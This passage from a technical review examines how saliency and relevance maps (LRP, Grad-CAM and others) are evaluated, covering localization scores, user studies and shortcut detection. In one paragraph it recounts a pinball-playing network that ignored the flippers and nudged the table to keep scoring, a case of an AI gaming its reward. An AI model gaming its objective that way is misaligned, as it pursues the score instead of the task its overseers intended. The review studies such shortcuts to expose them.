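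This version does not reward noise that was already present before randomization, but it misses changes in where the relevance falls, because the entropy depends only on which values occur. If randomizing the network moved all the relevance from a cat to the sofa without changing the values, the score would be zero, the same as for a map that had not changed.

Researchers still use the 2018 version of the test and draw conclusions from it that it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized the layers of a vision transformer designed to be interpretable, found that the maps before and after had little in common, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". A low similarity shows only that the map responds to the weights. The comparison between two classes on an unaltered network is easier to interpret and requires only one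 extra backward pass and no random weights, but none of these revised tests includes it.

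## Should a map agree with where people would look?

Localization tests compare the map with a region that somebody has marked as correct, usually the outline of an object or a box around it. Unlike removal tests, which alter the picture, and randomization tests, which alter the network, they leave both unchanged. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the marked region only shows where the object is, and the network may have relied on something else.

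### Three localization scores

Suppose a picture has 16 pixels, the object fills the four at the top left, and a map assigns these values:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 & 4 & 0 \\ 5 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest relevance and counts a hit if it lies inside the marked region. Here the 8 is inside, so the map scores a hit. The score for a collection is the share of hits, for example 0.7 if 70 of 100 maps hit. It is easy to do well by accident, because always choosing the centre of the picture already gives a good score (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*).

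Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap. The user picks a threshold, and the pixels above it form a set *A*. If *B* is the marked region, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

With a threshold of 40% of the maximum, *A* contains the pixels valued 8, 6, 5 and 4. Three of these lie on the object, and *A* and the object together cover five pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 60%, the pixel valued 4 drops out and the IoU rises to 0.75. IoU is lower when a map leaves out any part of the object, even if the network recognises dogs by their faces and ignores the rest.

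In weakly supervised localization, the map is used to detect objects with a network trained only on class labels, without boxes. The user draws the tightest box around the largest connected group of pixels above the threshold and counts it as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box is high enough, often at least 0.5. At the 40% threshold, the box in the example is two pixels by three and its IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. At 60%, it matches the object exactly. If the required IoU were 0.7, the same map would fail at the 40% threshold and pass at 60%.

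### Where the object is and what the network used

All three scores measure faithfulness only if the classifier uses the evidence a person would use. The classifier that recognises wolves by the snow uses different evidence, so a faithful map of its "wolf" score misses in the pointing game and has an IoU with the animal close to zero. A program that outlines animals without using the classifier gets a hit and an IoU close to 1.

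Real classifiers also rely on backgrounds. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and detected a "herd of sheep" on a green hillside with no sheep.

Applied papers often take the premise for granted. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* shows a few Grad-CAM maps that fall on abnormal cells and calls this "compelling evidence" that the network learned real signs of disease. Yet the mean IoU between its maps and the pathologists' outlines was only 0.08, which the paper attributes to the coarseness of Grad-CAM rather than counting it against the network. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better scores for Grad-CAM, with a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 0.91. These scores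 alone do not establish that the network relied on the tumours, since any program that outlined tumours would also score well.

### Questions about a known object

Annotators mark what they would use, but someone who designs the task can control where the information is. Arras and colleagues did this with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The program that generates the question also identifies the object it is about, so no human has to mark it.

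Arras and colleagues' benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 pictures with 3 to 10 objects each, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues made maps for its correct answers and computed two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance on the target object, the same ratio that Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed for boxes. Rank accuracy is the share of the *K* most relevant pixels that are on the object, where *K* is the number of pixels in the object. The 16-pixel map above would score 20/25 = 0.8 for mass accuracy and 3/4 = 0.75 for rank accuracy.

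These are the averages for the simple questions, with the share of relevance on any object in the last column:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with the bounded-pixel rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
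| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Among the LRP variants, z-plus in all hidden layers did best. The exact rule was alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0, because some activations in this network can be negative. Using epsilon in the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower scores, using it in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it everywhere "performed very poorly". The combination of rules that had done best on photographs therefore had no advantage here.

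Sixt and colleagues report that z-plus produces nearly the same map for every class. Arras and colleagues say they could not confirm that this harms the maps in their 12-layer network, where relevance moved to a different object when the question changed. The two findings are compatible because the question enters the network halfway up and changes the activations above that point, and z-plus divides relevance according to activations. The map can therefore change with the question even if the rule is insensitive to which answer it explains. Comparing the maps for two different answers to the same question would test this, but the benchmark uses only the answer the network gave.

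The scores also reflect favourable choices of settings. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark itself, without a separate set of questions for the final comparison. They also tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three colour values into one number, and for mass accuracy the best ones squared the relevance. Squaring concentrates a map on its highest values. If a pixel on the object has a relevance of 3 and one outside has 1, the object's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after. For integrated gradients, mass accuracy was 0.71 with an average-colour reference, which is grey, but 0.27 with a black one. A grey reference gives a grey background almost no relevance, whatever the network does with it.

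Even in this controlled task, Arras and colleagues have to assume that the network relies on the target object. They acknowledge that it could recognise shapes from shadows, which their outlines leave out. As a check, they looked separately at questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, about the same as for all simple questions. This is good evidence that the network uses the target, but it may use other objects too. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to rule out the other spheres, and this one processes positions in pairs. Some relevance on a neighbouring sphere may therefore be faithful, and a faithful map would not necessarily score 1, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.80 is weak evidence about faithfulness. Grad-CAM's result is harder to explain this way, because about two thirds of its relevance fell on a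 background that is the same in every picture. Low resolution is part of the cause, since its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target was large.

### Photographs that cannot affect the score

Rao and colleagues instead used real photographs and controlled the network's connections. They started from the grid pointing game, mentioned earlier, which scores a map by the share of its positive relevance that falls on the correct one of four photographs. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so that one photograph was unlikely to contain evidence for another's class. But when a grid contained two breeds of dog, the second dog did affect the first one's class score, so relevance on both dogs may have been faithful.

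In the stricter version of the grid test, each of the four photographs is processed separately and has its own final classifier, so any relevance that one classifier's map places on the other three photographs is certainly wrong. Two opposite corners of the grid show the same class, to catch methods that mark everything resembling that class.

Grad-CAM failed this test because it applies each channel's average gradient at every position. Suppose a "dog" channel has a gradient of 1 throughout the connected photograph and 0 in the other three, so its average is 0.25. If the channel's activation is 8 on both dogs, Grad-CAM gives both 8 × 0.25 = 2, although only one can influence the score. Gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. LRP was also nearly perfect, although the cancelling layer described earlier can make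 z-plus fail.

LRP did better than any other method on ordinary grids, where all four photographs are connected. Rao and colleagues used epsilon in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and the bounded-pixel rule at the input. They then replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and varied γ from 0 to 0.25. The maps localized poorly up to γ = 0.01, especially at the pixels, and well at higher values.

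Their explanation is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of faithfulness. At the last convolutional layer, even simple methods locate the right photograph. A rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves the signs of that relevance as it passes down through the lower layers, so the pixel map also highlights the right photograph. LRP's score therefore improved as the rule left out more of what the lower layers had computed. The disconnected grid also cannot detect errors within the right photograph. A map with all its relevance on the sky above the dog would get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

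### Radiologists and art historians

Comparing maps with experts' judgments again raises the question of what the network used. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2022) tested seven methods, including LRP, on networks that detect ten kinds of finding in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to measure how well experts agree with each other.

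Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate in the pointing game was on average 29.4% below that of the second group, and its IoU was about a quarter lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. A map could also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the map's IoU was only 0.078, but its highest point was a hit.

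The network was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. It ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random one without 96.9% of the time. But Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either the network recognised these patients by something else, or Grad-CAM's coarse grid missed thin tubes. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the method is responsible for poor localization. Covering the devices and running the network again would help settle this.

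The human outlines are not a perfect standard either. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped with the first group's outlines 56.1% better than the second group's outlines did. This is probably because experts disagree about where the edges of consolidation are, rather than because Grad-CAM locates it better than radiologists do.

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) also measures how much people agree. It examines CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a text matches a picture. In an online survey in summer 2025, 33 participants looked at seven artworks, each with two terms, such as "snake" or "Virgin Mary". They marked the regions they considered relevant to a term, then ranked seven maps by how well each matched those regions. The study did not test LRP.

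Participants preferred CLIP Surgery (which changes how CLIP processes the picture), LeGrad (which uses gradients from attention layers) and ScoreCAM (which masks parts of the picture). They ranked Grad-CAM and two methods derived from it near the bottom. A separate test of weakly supervised localization on nearly 2,000 artworks gave similar results. On one of its two collections, with a required IoU of 0.3, CLIP Surgery found the right box in 52% of cases, LeGrad in 44% and Grad-CAM in 27%. This consistency is unsurprising, because both tests measure whether the map covers the place where people see the thing named, not what CLIP's score depends on.

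Schneider measured agreement between participants with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. It was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake in a painting of Adam and Eve, but low for "lustful". In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many participants wrongly marked two other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. Most had only basic training in art history, so specialists might have done better. Still, a faithful map of a model that identified Mary correctly would have scored lower for disagreeing with these participants.

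### Is plausibility worth having?

The main argument for plausibility is that explanations are for people. *XRelevanceCAM*, a paper on identifying tissue during surgery, argues that surgeons put more trust in maps that agree with clinical knowledge. Checking plausibility can also help expose a bad model. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, an account of the X-ray study, says that maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas they do. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* applies this idea to LRP by checking whether relevance lies within hand-drawn outlines of the lungs. A bright patch at the edge of the X-ray would be a good reason to investigate the model.

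But this only works if the method can produce implausible maps. Suppose half of a hospital's candidate networks rely on the lesion and the other half on a printed marker at the edge of the image. One attribution method highlights the true evidence 90% of the time and the wrong region otherwise. If it highlights the lesion, there is a 90% chance that the network relies on the lesion. A second method always highlights the lesion, so its map leaves the chance at 50%. Yet if we score both methods by how often they highlight the lesion, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 1. Choosing by this score favors the second method, even though its maps can never reveal that a network relies on the marker.

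Gaining people's trust is therefore a poor goal for a map unless the network deserves that trust. Schneider warns that a map's legibility "can be deceptive". Localization scores also correlate only weakly with people's accuracy when they use the maps, as a later section discusses.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether networks trained to withstand noise, which tend to produce more plausible maps, also produce more faithful ones. Their test shifts every pixel slightly in proportion to its relevance and measures the drop in accuracy. They concluded that these networks are not, in general, more explainable. The test is not a neutral measure of faithfulness, because it favours the gradient, which by definition points in the direction where the score changes fastest. But the result shows that more plausible maps need not do better on a test of the network's behaviour.

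A localization test can provide evidence of faithfulness if the researcher knows independently what the network uses and if that sometimes differs from what a person would choose. In the hospital example, the test has to include some networks known to rely on the marker. If it includes only networks that rely on the lesion, the method that always highlights the lesion still scores higher. On networks that rely on the marker, that method never highlights the marker, while the other method does so 90% of the time.

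CLEVR-XAI meets the first condition reasonably well, but a program that interpreted the question correctly and ignored the network would still get a perfect score. The disconnected grid prevents this, because two of its photographs show the same class and only the network's wiring determines which one can affect the output. Researchers could build a similar test for backgrounds by training one network on wolves in snow and another on wolves in varied surroundings, then editing the pictures to confirm that only the first network relies on snow. They could then check whether the relevance moves from the snow to the animal when they explain the second network.

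## Do the maps help people predict or check a model?

Experiments that show people the maps, which localization tests don't require, measure three things: whether people like or trust a map, whether they can predict the model's output, and whether they can catch its errors. Only the last two bear on understanding, because participants can get the answer wrong. The researcher can mark a trust rating right or wrong only by knowing whether the model deserves trust. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Lai and Tan of a program that detects deceptive reviews. Highlighting words in a review made people trust the program more, even when the words were random.

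Tests of how well people predict a model's outputs or catch its errors can also mislead. If a classifier labels animal photographs accurately, anyone who recognizes the animals can predict most of its labels and spot the wrong ones without knowing how it works. A comparison group without maps shows how well people do by recognizing the animals alone.

### Forecasting a network from its LRP maps

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested LRP maps made with the alpha-beta rule at α = 2 and β = −1 (the paper gives β as 1, which is the same setting under the other common sign convention). The network was a VGG-16 that they had fine-tuned to detect 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC photographs. They deliberately stopped short of the best accuracy then possible so that the network would have weaknesses for people to find.

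The 64 participants all had a technical background. They predicted whether the network would detect a cat in each of seven pictures and a horse in each of seven others, and earned 50 pence per correct prediction on top of a fixed £8. For each prediction, they could study 12 similar training pictures with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these 12 pictures. Nobody saw a map of the picture they were asked about, so the maps could help only if people learned something from them that applied to new pictures.

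Participants who saw the maps got 60.7% of their predictions right, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. That is a ratio of 1.10 on Colin and colleagues' measure of usefulness, or less than one more correct prediction per person over 14 pictures. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Half of each group also saw bar charts of the network's class scores, which made no significant difference. Participants were about equally confident in every condition.

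The forecasts look worse when set beside two simple strategies that need no maps. The participants' figures here combine both groups:

| Task pictures | Number | Participants | Always answer "yes" | Assume the network is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal present, network reports it | 6 | 79.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal absent, network reports it | 4 | 46.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Animal present, network misses it | 4 | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
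| All | 14 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% |

Someone who always answered "yes" would have scored higher than the average of either group. The examples offered a clue to this strategy, since the network had reported the animal in nine out of every 12. Participants instead tended to assume that the network was right, expecting a correct result in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in 42.9%.

The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the network's two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%. These are consistent with the overall 60.7% if they are for the group that saw maps. In that case, nearly all the benefit came from pictures the network got wrong, where people most need help. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about each type of outcome separately, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no pictures in which the network correctly reported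 nothing.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Before each forecast, participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, made up 83.9% of the features named by participants who saw maps and 54.6% of those named by participants who didn't. People without maps more often mentioned the background, colours or image quality. Participants who saw the maps evidently took them seriously, yet this barely improved their forecasts. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the maps may have drawn attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but have no location to highlight. The study does not establish whether those properties mattered to this network.

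Other LRP maps might do better. The study covered two animals, one network and one propagation rule, and Sixt and colleagues found that this rule, at this setting, loses much of the distinction between classes. The task pictures all had middling class scores, because pilot participants had found high scores too easy to predict and scores near the threshold almost impossible. LRP gave people only a small advantage, even though the researchers had chosen it partly because most pilot participants preferred its object contours to the patches that another method highlighted.

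### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In the 2015 LRP paper's scenario, an expert looks at a map of a particular decision and judges whether to accept that decision. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar task with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations, but not LRP. Of the three classifiers, BagNet maps the evidence from small regions of the picture, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches of training photographs.

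In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. This result measures trust, but it is informative because the researchers knew these predictions were wrong.

The main task in Kim and colleagues' study tested whether people could catch a model's errors. Participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The study used bird species and hid their names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even so, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. These figures summarise several kinds of explanation, not relevance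 maps alone.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* asked participants to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which people do inconsistently, and presented the prototype methods differently from the way those models work. The first criticism is partly fair for the confidence ratings, but weaker for the task of choosing between four predictions, because that task has a right answer. The second criticism does not apply to Grad-CAM.

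In a related task, Shen and Huang (2020) asked users to identify incorrectly predicted labels with or without explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that people who can see the labels may answer from their own knowledge of the objects, which is why *HIVE* hid the labels.

An experiment on a model that answers questions about pictures suggests why people find maps of wrong predictions convincing. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) showed participants a picture and a question, and gave some of them a map of the model's attention weights. Participants were offered a bonus for correctly judging whether the model would get the answer right. Those without maps judged correctly 57.18% of the time, and those with maps 56.87%.

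Participants tended to expect a correct answer when the map marked the part of the picture that the question was about. Ray and colleagues tested this rule by comparing the maps with records of where people had looked when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so a plausible map could not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, when asked what kind of truck a picture showed, the model attended to the truck but answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

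Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and showed users a Grad-CAM map of that prediction. They report that users became about 30% better at judging whether the model was correct when they saw these error maps together with improved attention maps. The result shows that people can use a coloured map if it carries information about errors. However, some of that information came from the second network rather than from an explanation of the first.

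### Ratings and readability in 2026

Two studies from 2026 used newer methods but did not ask participants to predict an output or catch an error. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured liking and trust. It showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, gradient maps for 20 pictures of clothing and everyday objects. Each picture came with maps from three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it, and one with adversarial training plus a layer that smooths the network's internal activations.

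The students rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the map gave sufficient information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. They also picked the most comprehensible of the three maps. The table sets their answers beside each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures:

| Training | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, objects | Sufficiency | Trust | Picked as clearest |
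|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students put the least trust in the network that was right most often on unaltered pictures. The other two networks withstood deliberate attacks far better, with about 54% accuracy on the object pictures compared with 5%, so they deserved more trust in that respect. But the students' written comments were about how the maps looked. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and said the smoothed ones matched the object better. The ratings are good evidence that smoothing makes gradient maps more pleasant to read, but they don't show much about whether the students understood the networks.

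In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants a task with right answers. The maps explained models that match pictures with words, including CLIP. Such maps often highlight the most prominent object even when the word names something absent, such as a dog when the word is "sheep". To correct this, the researchers took the list of numbers that represents "sheep" in the model and subtracted the part it shares with related words before computing the map.

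Each participant saw 31 maps without the words that had produced them. The pictures contained at least two objects, and the participant had to say whether the model was focusing on one object, the other or neither. One map was an easy attention check, which 98% of participants passed. The other 30 came from five attribution methods, with and without the correction. People identified the target more often with the correction (F(1, 1950) = 149.8), and the choice of method also made a large difference (F(4, 1950) = 87.1). The correction explains about 7% of the variance and the method about 15%, in each case after excluding variance due to the other factor. Confidence and trust rose with accuracy.

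Participants in this experiment inferred which question had been put to the model, which is close to predicting the model's answer but not the same. The experiment tests whether people can read a map, which they must be able to do before they can learn anything from it. LRP was not among the five methods. A z-plus map that looks the same for every class would do badly, because nobody could tell from it whether the question had been about the dog or the horse. But a readable map need not be faithful, and a participant who correctly answers "the dog" has not shown that they can predict when the model will mistake a dog for something else.

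### The tag in the corner of the horse pictures

The best evidence that LRP can help people check a model comes from experts rather than recruited participants. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers of the PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. Both had excellent accuracy on horses. In the LRP maps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the lower left corner of the picture.

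That corner contained a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one of these tags, and nobody had noticed that they appeared only on horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to test whether the tag influenced the classifiers. Cutting it out greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They named such classifiers after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

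The same study used maps to examine a network that had learned to play a computer pinball game. After long training, relevance had moved from the flippers to a few high-scoring switches. When the researchers watched those games, they found that the network never used the flippers and instead nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over a switch.

In both cases the map only showed where to look. People had to recognise the text as a source tag, find out that it occurred mainly with horses, know that this made it a bad reason to label a photograph "horse", and think of edits that would confirm the model relied on it. The map was still essential in practice, because people rarely look through all 9,963 photographs in the data set, and an accuracy score would not have directed them to the corner.

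Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts many maps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Measure how similar the maps are to one another.
3. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix of these similarities to judge how many groups there are, and assign each map to one.
4. Look at the groups and work out what each has in common.

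In the simplest form of spectral clustering, $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of maps *i* and *j*, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. The matrix to analyse is

$$L = D - W$$

The graph Laplacian built from the similarities between maps has one eigenvalue at or near zero for each well-separated group, followed by a jump to larger values. Suppose four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the jump after 0.4 indicates two groups.

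SpRAy separated the maps for the horse pictures into four groups: relevance on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, and on the tag in wide pictures. SpRAy produces only the groups, so a person has to see that two of them show the same tag in pictures of different shapes, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that this summary needs no human interaction.

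SpRAy's more striking success was finding a shortcut in the neural network that had looked sound. The network's maps for "aeroplane" fell into clearly separate groups, and in one group the relevance lay along the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed it when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

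SpRAy used only the LRP maps, so the evidence of the shortcut must have been in them. But the experts who looked at those maps, several of whom had helped invent LRP, did not see it until a computer had grouped the maps for them.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which shares several authors with the 2019 study, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) say that SpRAy still takes considerable manual analysis, especially for a collection as large as ImageNet. They also say that success in reading individual maps depends on the examiner's "keen perception and domain knowledge". Whether a feature counts as a shortcut often depends on what an expert expects the model to do.

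The horse and aeroplane cases show that experts can expose real defects with LRP, but not how often this works. Nobody gave a second group of experts the same classifiers without maps, or counted the shortcuts that both the viewers and the clustering missed.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers have to know which models are defective to count such misses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted the shortcuts themselves. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray from one age group, so that a network could recognise the group by the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

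They checked each network by adding the signal to pictures that lacked it. If this switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, they counted the network as defective. If it did so less than 10% of the time for every signal and class, they counted the network as normal. They then made maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LRP, and compared them by SSIM in several ways:

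- *When the user knows the signal.* On pictures with the tag, does the defective network's map resemble a map of the tag alone?
- *When the user does not know it.* On pictures without the tag, do the maps from the defective and the normal network differ? If not, nothing will alert the user.
- *False alarms.* On pictures with the tag, does the normal network's map also make it look as if the network relied on the tag?

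The maps revealed a tag or stripes to someone who knew what to look for. They were worse at revealing the blur, and they raised false alarms about normal networks. When the signal was unknown, none of the methods reliably distinguished a defective network from a normal one.

The result for unknown signals is less damaging to the maps than it seems, because even a faithful map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. The failure came partly from the choice of pictures, which also helps reconcile the result with the horse classifier. If a fifth of the pictures in a class carry a tag, someone who looks at ten random maps has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one picture in a hundred carries it, the chance is below 10%.

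Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people would notice faulty models. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told half the participants about possible shortcuts and left the others to find them. The ratings are a kind of trust rating, but here they measure whether participants caught faulty models, because the researchers knew which models should not be recommended.

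Without a warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect the defective models. When participants were warned, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals. The SSIM comparisons indicate that the maps do mark a visible signal when the picture contains it, but, as with the aeroplanes, this was not enough to help people, even those who had been told to be suspicious. This result is for SmoothGrad. LRP maps might be easier to read, but the small effect Alqaraawi and colleagues found gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

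Adebayo and colleagues regard their finding as consistent with earlier work, including studies by Alqaraawi and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues (2020), which they cite as evidence that practitioners struggle to use explanations to find shortcuts. This somewhat overstates what Alqaraawi and colleagues' LRP study shows, since its participants had to predict the model's outputs and the study had no planted shortcut for them to find.

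The title of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) closely echoes the earlier paper's title but claims that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. The paper proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task and compare the results. Such a score can show that explanations of defective models differ from those of normal ones, and SpRAy's discovery of the padding shows that these differences can exist where people see none. But to overturn the result with 200 participants, a study would have to find that people shown the explanations without a warning reject the defective model more often than people shown only its predictions.

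## Do the automatic scores predict which maps help people?

Researchers can only tell whether a proxy score predicts usefulness by measuring both on the same maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did this for three localization scores, and Colin and colleagues did it for deletion and two similar scores. None of the scores in either study predicted well which maps would help people, though both studies could have missed a moderate relation.

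### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 lay participants a picture, the label that a ResNet-34 network had given it, and the network's confidence in that label. Participants had to decide whether the label was right. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three random training pictures of that class. One group had only this information. Each of the other groups also had one of these aids:

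- *Grad-CAM.*
- *Extremal perturbation*, a map that marks the set of pixels, of a fixed size, that gives the class the highest confidence.
- *An object detector*, a separate network that marks the most striking object and does not use the classifier at all.
- *Nearest training pictures*, the three pictures from the predicted class that look most similar to the classifier's last convolutional layer.

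The researchers had also planned to test the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

They used 450 pictures from ImageNet and 450 of dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial pictures, with small alterations that caused the network to give a wrong label. The average accuracies were:

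| What participants saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Object detector | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Nearest training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the nearest training pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM and the object detector did, and the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, nothing beat the confidence score, and both extremal perturbation and the nearest pictures made people significantly less accurate. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dog breeds.

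The maps appear to help more on a more typical mix of pictures. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Participants then scored 84.79% with only the classifier's confidence shown and up to 88.77% with a heatmap. But the object detector produced at least two points of this four-point gain, so much of the benefit may have come from pointing out the object rather than showing what the classifier relied on.

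The nearest pictures probably helped on ImageNet because they gave people something to compare the original picture with. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", participants saw three lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the original picture lacked. A heatmap tends to mark the bird whether the label is right or wrong.

Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision did the same ImageNet task. The six who used the nearest pictures averaged 76.67%, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, below the lay average. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. A standard *t*-test on the published averages and spreads gives *p* ≈ 0.09 for the difference between them.

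### Localization scores, picture by picture

For each collection, Nguyen and colleagues took the 150 unaltered pictures that the network had labelled correctly. They scored the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps by how well each map matched a box around the object, and correlated these scores with participants' accuracy on the same pictures. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. The other correlations were all between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation, 0.22, means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

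The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because noise in either measurement weakens a correlation:

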